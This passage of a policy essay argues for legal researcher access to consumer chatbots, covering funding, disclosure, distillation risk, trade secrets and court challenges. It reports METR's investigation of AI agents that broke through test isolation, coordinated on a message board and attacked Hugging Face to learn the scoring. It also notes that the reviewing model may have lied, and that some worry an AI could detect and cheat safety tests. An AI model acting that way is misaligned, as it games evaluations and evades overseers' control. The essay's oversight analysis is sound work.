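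The law should also stop companies from using research access to study a competitor's product. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit work and the industry. For researchers who only run simulated conversations, disclosure is probably enough. Waiting periods would make more sense for those who see confidential information.

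### METR's $400,000 investigation

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how expensive outside scrutiny can be and how many ways a company can influence it. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI got around the barriers meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the test was scored.

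Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, went to OpenAI's offices to work out what had happened. They had planned on two days but spent six, over three visits. The evidence included more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much for the team to read in that time, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading.

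METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free API credits, and it estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. That would pay for about 30 studies at $13,000 each, with 3,600 simulated conversations per study. OpenAI also raised the team's rate limit tenfold.

TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) pointed out that the same company funded the investigation, provided the tool for it and was its subject. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model had lied. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood contractor, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

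OpenAI's control of the evidence and the text was probably a greater threat to METR's independence than the free credits. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate, and the two sides agreed that the text would not cover the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to fix the problem. The credits look bad, but METR relies on donations, and it refuses funding from AI companies and donations from employees of the leading ones.

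The evidence was also incomplete at first. The roughly 285 transcripts METR had on its first two visits covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. After METR's draft pointed out the gap, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied transcripts covering more than 90%. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but METR could not have required it.

METR also worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It acknowledges that this affected its judgment calls on drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. A legal right of access would have eased that worry, but paying for the credits from another source would not have removed it.

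### Four ways to pay

| Source of money | Who controls it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Free company credits | The company | The company can stop supplying its critics |
| Levy on companies | An independent fund | Companies may lobby over who runs the fund |
| Public funds | A government research agency | Budgets and priorities change with governments |
| Capped prices | Researchers with their own grants | Teams without grants still can't afford large studies |

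Free credits are quick to arrange and cost the company less than their list price. But a researcher who will need more credits next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

A levy would fund assessments without letting companies choose or directly pay their own assessors. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none became dependent on a single company. Koivula and Tlaie cite the energy company Enron, whose auditor earned millions from consulting for it and overlooked signs of fraud.

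The fund was designed for voluntary contributions and for assessing advanced models, so it would need changes for consumer chatbots. A companion app that rents another company's model may spend almost nothing on data centres, so it would pay almost nothing into the fund. A levy based on user numbers would reach such apps. The DSA already charges the largest platforms an annual fee based partly on user numbers and capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income, though the money pays for the Commission's supervision and not for outside research. At $13,000 per study, $10 million would cover the AI costs of more than 750 studies, though in practice much of the money would go to salaries.

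Public funds would also make researchers less dependent on the companies. Harrington and Vermeulen suggest using a US pilot programme that already gives researchers computing resources. But if the government bought API credits at the list price, taxpayers would pay OpenAI a profit for letting researchers test ChatGPT.

The law could cap the price of access at what the computing costs the company, much as telecoms regulators limit what network owners charge their rivals. A company couldn't then reward friendly researchers with lower prices or drive away critics with higher ones. Someone would have to check the company's figures, and a cap wouldn't help a team with no money. The best arrangement is probably a levy that pays for grants, combined with a cap so that the companies don't earn the money back.

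### Publishing the findings

Companies and evaluators have tried several arrangements. A questionnaire in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) lists four:

- The evaluators publish without the company's approval.
- They publish after the company has reviewed the report and possibly redacted it.
- The company promises in advance to reprint an independent report without redactions.
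- The company publishes the report itself after reviewing it.

A company has a fair claim to see confidential findings early, since it can spot mistakes. Brundage and colleagues would give it a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting it influence the conclusions. This review can be quick. METR sent OpenAI its greatly expanded report on 19 August, received redactions the next day and published a week after submission. Counted from the first draft and including two further visits, the process took 25 days. The 30 business days in the EU's Code of Practice therefore look like a generous upper limit. A study that uses only simulated users and contains no confidential information shouldn't need a review at all.

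The law would also have to limit what the company can remove. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much transparency as possible by default. Its exceptions, as the UK AISI summarises them, include sensitive details about weapons or cyberattacks and ways to get around a model's safeguards, but not failure rates that would embarrass the company.

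Trade secrets are harder, because a company can apply the label to almost anything. OpenAI let METR quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, although METR's private report had more than 100. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. It also opened the report by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. A law could require a similar statement in every report that a company has redacted, so that readers would at least know when something important was missing.

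### Reporting dangerous flaws first

Security researchers have long practiced coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they tell the software's maker about a flaw, allow enough time to fix it and only then tell the public (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, 2024).

The delay makes sense when publication would help someone exploit the flaw. If a certain phrase reliably gets a chatbot to explain suicide methods, the researcher should tell the company first. But if the chatbot stops mentioning crisis lines after 90 messages, the researcher should be free to publish immediately, because parents could use that knowledge straight away and nobody could do much harm with it.

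Flaws in AI systems can be hard to report. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that many researchers didn't know which to use, or that they existed. The main forms at Anthropic and Google, and one of OpenAI's two, cover security vulnerabilities, so a report that a chatbot mishandled a user's crisis might not fit. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. Most have no standard field for whether the flaw appeared in the app or through the API.

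Longpre and colleagues built a shared form to replace some of this work. The researcher first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the researcher to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise, the researcher fills in at least six fields and can send the same report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. This would be useful when a companion app runs on another company's model, because both companies may need to fix something.

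Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to shape the form, and several organisations have agreed to connect to it. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. The form doesn't prepare reports for regulators, so a law would have to add that for the regulator to know how long a company took to respond.

### Deadlines, penalties and proof

A contested DSA request can take eight months or more, which would be far too slow for simulated tests. The law could instead require a decision on accreditation within 30 working days. Researchers also need a quick appeal when a company suspends their account. Harrington and Vermeulen want companies to give reasons, use independent reviewers and guarantee a response time.

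Simulated tests should continue while the company appeals, because they do little damage even if the company wins. Access to real conversations should wait until the appeal is decided, because their disclosure to researchers can't be undone.

A single fine at the end of a long case, like the one X received, gives a company little reason to hurry. A daily penalty makes delay expensive, and the DSA already allows one of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for failing to comply with certain orders.

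The hardest requirement to enforce is that researchers get the same product as the public. As proof, the company could give the regulator a digital fingerprint of each version, a short code that changes whenever anyone alters the model, the hidden instructions or the filters. The research API would return that version's code with every reply. Companies often run several versions at once to compare them, so they would also have to report what share of users had each one.

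A dishonest company could send the correct code from the wrong system. The regulator would therefore need the power to inspect the company's servers without warning, and researchers should keep comparing the research API with ordinary accounts.

### A model clause

The following text is an illustration and doesn't come from any law or bill.

The law should require any provider of a consumer AI platform with over one million monthly users to offer accredited researchers a research API that matches the public product, including its protections for children, and to keep each version available for two years. An independent body should accredit researchers within 30 working days, whatever their employer or nationality, and approve access to user data case by case. Providers should fund this research through a levy based on user numbers. They should be allowed to review confidential findings for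 30 days and remove only personal data, trade secrets and dangerous instructions, marking each cut. Simulated testing should continue during appeals. The regulator should be allowed to inspect any version and required to impose daily fines for breaches.

| Part | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Companies offering only the bare model, retiring a version before anyone can repeat a test, or escaping the law because their app is smaller than ChatGPT |
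| 2 | Companies choosing their own critics, long waits for low-risk tests, and loose access to private conversations |
| 3 | Researchers depending on the goodwill of the company they study |
| 4 | Companies burying a finding, or cutting it without readers knowing |
| 5 | Companies using appeals to run out the clock, or giving researchers a safer product than the public gets |

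## How strong are the companies' objections?

Companies have rarely had to argue against a research API, because most laws and bills so far have dealt with audits, reports and safety features. Most of their objections therefore come from disputes over those measures, and some apply to research access better than others. The privacy objection concerns real conversations, and using secure facilities and small samples resolves much of it. The other objections also apply to tests with simulated users.

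### Security

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) provides the best evidence for the security objection. The company found that three Chinese AI developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They were practising distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, and Anthropic's terms prohibit doing this to build a rival. Anthropic named education accounts, security research programmes and startups as the routes that fraudsters most often exploited. It didn't present this as an argument against research access, but a company could fairly say that a legal right to access would open another such route, which it would have no power to close.

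The US government takes the threat seriously. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models and called distillation the core of their strategy. In April, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University, had judged that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026).

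Whichever view is right, the copying went through channels open to paying customers. The advisory lists developer APIs, cloud providers, resellers and premium subscriptions that teams of developers bought in bulk and shared. A company that can buy millions of replies this way has little reason to apply for accreditation under a verified name.

Researchers can look like distillers, though. The study of 3,600 simulated conversations described earlier involves 198,000 exchanges, more than the 150,000 that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. Anthropic describes the signs of distillation as huge volume in a few narrow areas, repetitive prompts and content that is valuable for training. A researcher who runs hundreds of variations on a teenager's crisis shows the first two signs. The content differs, because the distillation campaigns targeted coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. A rival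 companion app might want to copy good replies to suicidal teenagers, but doing so would be unlikely to harm its users.

This resemblance is a reason to have accredited access. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. If a company mistook a researcher for a distiller, the researcher could unknowingly publish failure rates for answers that no ordinary user gets. Toner warns that measures against distillation are likely to flag legitimate activity too, and the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, worries that badly written laws could criminalise standard academic benchmarking. If researchers had registered keys, companies would know who was sending the prompts, and the law could forbid companies to alter the replies. CNAS (2026), a defence think tank, proposes a definition of illicit distillation based on unauthorised access, including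 the use of false credentials. That definition would not cover accredited researchers who kept to the conditions of their access.

The extra risk depends on what the research API contains:

| Part of the research API | What paying customers can already get | Extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| The app's replies, in bulk | Similar text, through subscriptions and the developer API | Very low |
| Age settings and test memories | Some settings on their own accounts | Very low |
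| Pinned versions | Some dated models, without the product layer | Low to moderate, because old versions keep flaws that the company has since fixed |
| Filter scores and switches | Usually nothing | High, because someone could reword a dangerous request until it passed |
| Raw reasoning and word probabilities | Varies by company | High, because they help most with copying a model |

Pinned versions probably don't help distillers much, since they want the newest model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Raw reasoning is more sensitive, and the advisory lists extracting it among the advanced tactics. Studies of consumer harm seldom need raw reasoning, so a standard research API could leave it out.

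The security objection therefore justifies strict checks on access to the filters, but it is a weak reason to refuse other access. Some risk would remain, because an accreditation body will occasionally approve someone it shouldn't, and honest researchers lose access keys, as one at METR did. Spending caps and identity checks would limit the damage.

### Trade secrets

TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, opposed the audits in Adam's Law partly because, it said, they would expose sensitive technical information to outsiders. In its letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, TechNet added that legislators had dropped audits from the state's 2025 chatbot law after companies raised the same concern.

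A small leak can do a lot of harm. Toner points out that the secrets behind a model often amount to a few sentences, and that researchers frequently carry them between companies when they change jobs. An academic who reads a company's filter design this year might join a competitor next year. A confidentiality agreement would forbid them to use what they had learned, but the company would struggle to prove that they had used it.

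But Toner also argues that most of the information the public needs overlaps little with trade secrets. Her examples include the results of safety tests, the goals a company trains its model to pursue, and its reasons for thinking its precautions are sufficient. She was discussing the most advanced models and national security, but the distinction applies equally well to consumer products. A chatbot's failure rate with suicidal 15-year-olds could embarrass its maker, but competitors couldn't use it to copy the chatbot.

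The replies are unlikely to qualify as trade secrets, since the company shows them to anyone who types a question. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI concludes that even mass distillation is very unlikely to support a trade-secret claim under current US law. Toner is less sure, and thinks that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data, which a safety test doesn't do, could count as improper acquisition of a secret.

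Hidden instructions are a borderline case. Some companies already publish theirs, so it is hard to argue that showing theirs to a few researchers would seriously harm the others. The companies have a better case for protecting filter designs. The exact score at which a filter acts may have taken long and expensive testing to set, and knowing it would help anyone trying to get around the filter.

Secure review would work for most of this material. Toner suggests that auditors could examine sensitive information at the company's offices under a confidentiality agreement. Researchers who reviewed a filter's design this way could report that it missed 40% of indirect statements about suicide (an invented figure) without revealing its settings.

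Delaying publication works when the secret will soon be out of date. A company loses little if researchers publish the hidden instructions of a version it retired six months ago. But if the company still uses the same filter two years later, the delay doesn't protect it, and the researchers would have to leave the details out permanently. Someone other than the company should decide which details to omit.

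Audits bring their own secrecy problem. According to a June 2026 analysis by California's Senate Judiciary Committee, a bill nearly identical to Adam's Law would have exempted audit reports from public records requests because the reports would contain the auditors' proprietary information. Parents could therefore have been refused a report to protect the auditor's methods, even if the chatbot company had nothing to hide. Academic researchers usually publish their methods, so they create less of this problem.

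### Cost and burden

The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that yearly risk assessments and audits would be disproportionately expensive for small companies. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce said that audits under European law are expensive and never really end. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarises both positions. A research API could cost more than an audit, because the company would have to build it, support its users and keep old versions running.

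A rough estimate suggests this would hurt companies with few users most. Suppose a company releases a new model every month and keeps each one for two years. If each model needs one server with eight AI chips, at $3 per chip per hour, keeping all 24 running would cost about $5 million a year. Ten engineers and support staff at $400,000 each would add $4 million. These figures are invented, and the largest models may need several servers each. The $9 million total would be less than one cent per user per year for ChatGPT, which has 1.2 billion weekly users, but $9 per user for a companion app with a million users, which could be more than the app earns from them.

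Companies could keep old versions available for much less. If they loaded old models for only one week a month, the server bill would fall by about three-quarters. Saved versions of a product that differ only in their hidden instructions can share one model, so they don't need separate servers. A company that rents the model for its companion app could leave storage to the supplier, provided the law placed a matching duty on the supplier.

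Computing is also getting cheaper. The research group Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling rapidly.

Safety researchers can't take full advantage of this, because much of the saving comes from switching to a cheaper model, and a team that wants to know how ChatGPT behaves has to test the model ChatGPT uses. In the $13,000 study described earlier, only about half the bill was for the model that played the teenager, which the team could replace with any other that played the part well enough. If the replacement cost a tenth as much, the whole study would still cost about $7,300.

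METR's $400,000 investigation was expensive because AI agents had produced an enormous amount of text. If agents write more as computing gets cheaper, long investigations may not get any cheaper. But tests of how a chatbot handles a crisis are far shorter, so METR's investigation is a poor guide to their cost.

The cost objection is therefore a good argument for treating small companies differently, but a weak one for exempting OpenAI or Google. The size threshold should depend on the number of users, because a revenue threshold like the one in Adam's Law probably exempts many companion apps. Small companies could start with the cheapest duties, such as allowing automated tests and providing test accounts for different ages, while only larger companies would have to keep old models.

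### Misleading results

Companies also complain that testers use contrived prompts that poorly represent normal use. In April 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots had engaged in sexual role-play with testers who posed as minors. A Meta spokesperson called the scenario "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". In 2024, OpenAI had similarly accused the *New York Times* of manipulating prompts to make ChatGPT reproduce the newspaper's articles.

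The complaint is partly fair. A persistent tester can get almost any chatbot to misbehave, and parents can't learn from one shocking transcript how likely their own child is to see something similar. If the tester needed 200 attempts and reports only the last, readers will think the chatbot misbehaves far more often than it does.

To supply the missing context, Meta said that sexual content had made up 0.02% of its chatbots' replies to users under 18 over 30 days. If such replies occurred at random, a teenager who received 1,000 replies would have an 18% chance of seeing at least one. They probably don't occur at random, so a small number of teenagers may see a lot of them. The figure also leaves out children whose accounts give an adult's age and depends on how well Meta's software recognises sexual content, and the reporters had no way to check any of this.

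Better access would let researchers test the complaint. They could start with the script that produced the bad reply and remove the tester's pressure one step at a time. Suppose the chatbot fails in 60% of conversations with a very persistent user and in none of 300 with a casual one. That would support Meta's complaint about normal use. If the chatbot still fails in 5% of the casual conversations, the complaint is wrong. If researchers tested a pinned version, one that doesn't change, Meta could rerun the same scripts on it and publish its own figures.

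Researchers would still need records of real use to find out how many teenagers push against the protections as hard as the testers did. Some certainly do, since teenagers often test limits and have more time to do so than journalists. A protection that works only for users who don't push against it would therefore serve this age group poorly.

Many failures don't require a contrived prompt. For example, mentioning normal laboratory results, as a patient ordinarily might, was enough to make ChatGPT Health's crisis banner disappear.

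The companies still have a concern about fairness. If only some of them have to open their products to researchers, researchers will find more failures in those products because they can examine them more closely. An app that shuts researchers out might then appear safer than one that lets them in. A law that covers every large company reduces this problem, and researchers can help by publishing the number of attempts alongside the number of failures.

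### Free speech, property and federal law

In the United States, companies could also challenge a research access law in court. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the California law took its trade secrets and compelled it to speak.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel companies to speak as well as its power to restrict their speech. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" that prevents deception. California's Senate Judiciary Committee relied partly on this case when it concluded that the notices in the state's chatbot bill were probably lawful.

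Two appeals court rulings from 2024 show which kinds of reporting duties are legally vulnerable. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit held that California probably couldn't make online services write reports on whether their designs might expose children to harmful content. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it held that the state probably couldn't make social networks report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. Both laws pushed companies to give opinions on contested subjects. A duty to report how many crisis messages an app displayed, or which version was running on 3 March, would call for statements much closer to plain fact. In 2026, the Ninth Circuit rejected a broad challenge to the California children's law, although parts of it remain blocked.

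Interactive testing looks even safer legally, because the company only has to let researchers use its product. The company might argue that the chatbot's replies are its own protected speech. Character.AI raised a First Amendment defence after the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, and a Florida judge rejected it. The case then settled, so no appeals court has ruled on that decision. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as AI makes more of the decisions. Even if the replies were protected speech, the company would be giving researchers much the same replies it already gives the public.

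**Taking of property.** The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can count as property. But Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted after a 1978 law set out how the government could use and disclose such data. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies hand over their ingredient lists, which the state could publish. A research access law is therefore easier to defend if it states the rules in advance and keeps genuine trade secrets confidential.

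A more recent case, *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), could affect where secure review takes place. The Supreme Court held that California had taken farm owners' property without compensation by giving union organisers a right to enter their farms. A company might cite this ruling against a law that requires it to let researchers into its offices. A research API, or a secure facility run by someone else, would be less open to this objection.

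**State and federal rules.** Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Companies have a legitimate worry, since each of the 50 states could require a different research API and accredit researchers differently.

That would be wasteful, but not necessarily unconstitutional. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork sold there even though most of the affected farms were in other states. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. But an executive order can't override state law by itself, and this one said the federal law Trump wanted should not override state protections for children. When Toner testified in April 2026,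 there was still no federal framework for AI, so state laws had little federal law to conflict with. States could avoid most of the duplication by recognising one another's accreditation and agreeing on a single technical standard, and a federal right of access would avoid all of it.

The companies' legal objections are strongest against rules that would force them to publish secrets or state opinions about harm, and weakest against a right for researchers to run simulated conversations. A court could still decide differently, because none of these rulings concerned a research API.

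### Are audits and company tests enough?

TechNet argued that outside audits don't necessarily make products safer than good internal testing. It also wanted California to wait for its 2025 chatbot law to take full effect, because "there is no empirical record" of whether that law works. This is a reasonable objection to adding rules too quickly, but it is also one of the better arguments for research access, since independent researchers could produce the missing record.

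Google makes a different version of the argument in its proposal for a new industry-run body, overseen by a federal agency, to govern the most advanced AI. Existing laws would cover less capable systems in wide use. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, discussed the proposal on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026). Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* criticises the plan for assuming that the current legal system can mostly handle familiar harms. Existing law does help by letting families sue, but the public learned how ChatGPT had talked to Adam Raine only because his parents went to court after his death. Testing could reveal similar failures before anyone is hurt.

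Companies do know their products best, and they have data that nobody else has. Their tests are a weak substitute for outside research mainly because the company chooses the questions and can keep the answers to itself. OpenAI's new protections for teenagers are a good example. According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety*, the company launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 and automatically moves users into it if they give an age between 13 and 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18. An auditor could confirm that the feature exists and that OpenAI follows its own policy. Parents might want to know other things:

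- How many 15-year-olds who mostly ask about homework does the software mistake for adults?
- Do the protections still work after two hours of conversation?
- Does a crisis message lead teenagers to call for help, or do they just close the app?

An audit could cover any of these, but it doesn't have to if the law only requires a check that the company has followed its procedures. The last question also concerns whether the procedure itself is any good, which someone checking compliance has no particular reason to ask. The Children's Advocacy Institute, a legal centre in San Diego, raised another problem, the risk that an AI would recognise a safety assessment and cheat. It wanted companies to assess this risk, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's April 2026 summary of its comments.

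Companies have also worked to shape the rules. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes bills introduced in early 2026 in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. They closely resembled an Oregon chatbot law, with three main differences. All except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have excluded popular Google and Meta products. The bills also limited who could sue a company, and many of the extra protections for children applied only when the company knew a user was a minor.

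Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill* alleges that Google's lobbyists wrote the Colorado bill. The group campaigns against large technology companies, and its claim is unproven. Google didn't answer Transformer's questions about its role. A vice president of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see".

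Lobbying doesn't always succeed. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that the New York State Assembly unanimously passed strict limits on children's chatbots despite significant opposition from technology and business groups. The Business Council of New York State had argued that the bill would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools.

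In California, companies won many changes and then accepted the result. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote of one set of amendments in April that most responded to the industry coalition's concerns. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reports that Sam Altman tried to speak to Governor Gavin Newsom in the week before legislators passed Adam's Law, though a person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly that week. OpenAI publicly endorsed the bill, including its audit requirement, shortly before the final vote. That makes it harder to believe that outside scrutiny is an unbearable burden for a company of its size.

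On the Friday before that vote, legislators removed the clause for researchers and narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue. It is unclear whether Altman influenced any of the changes.
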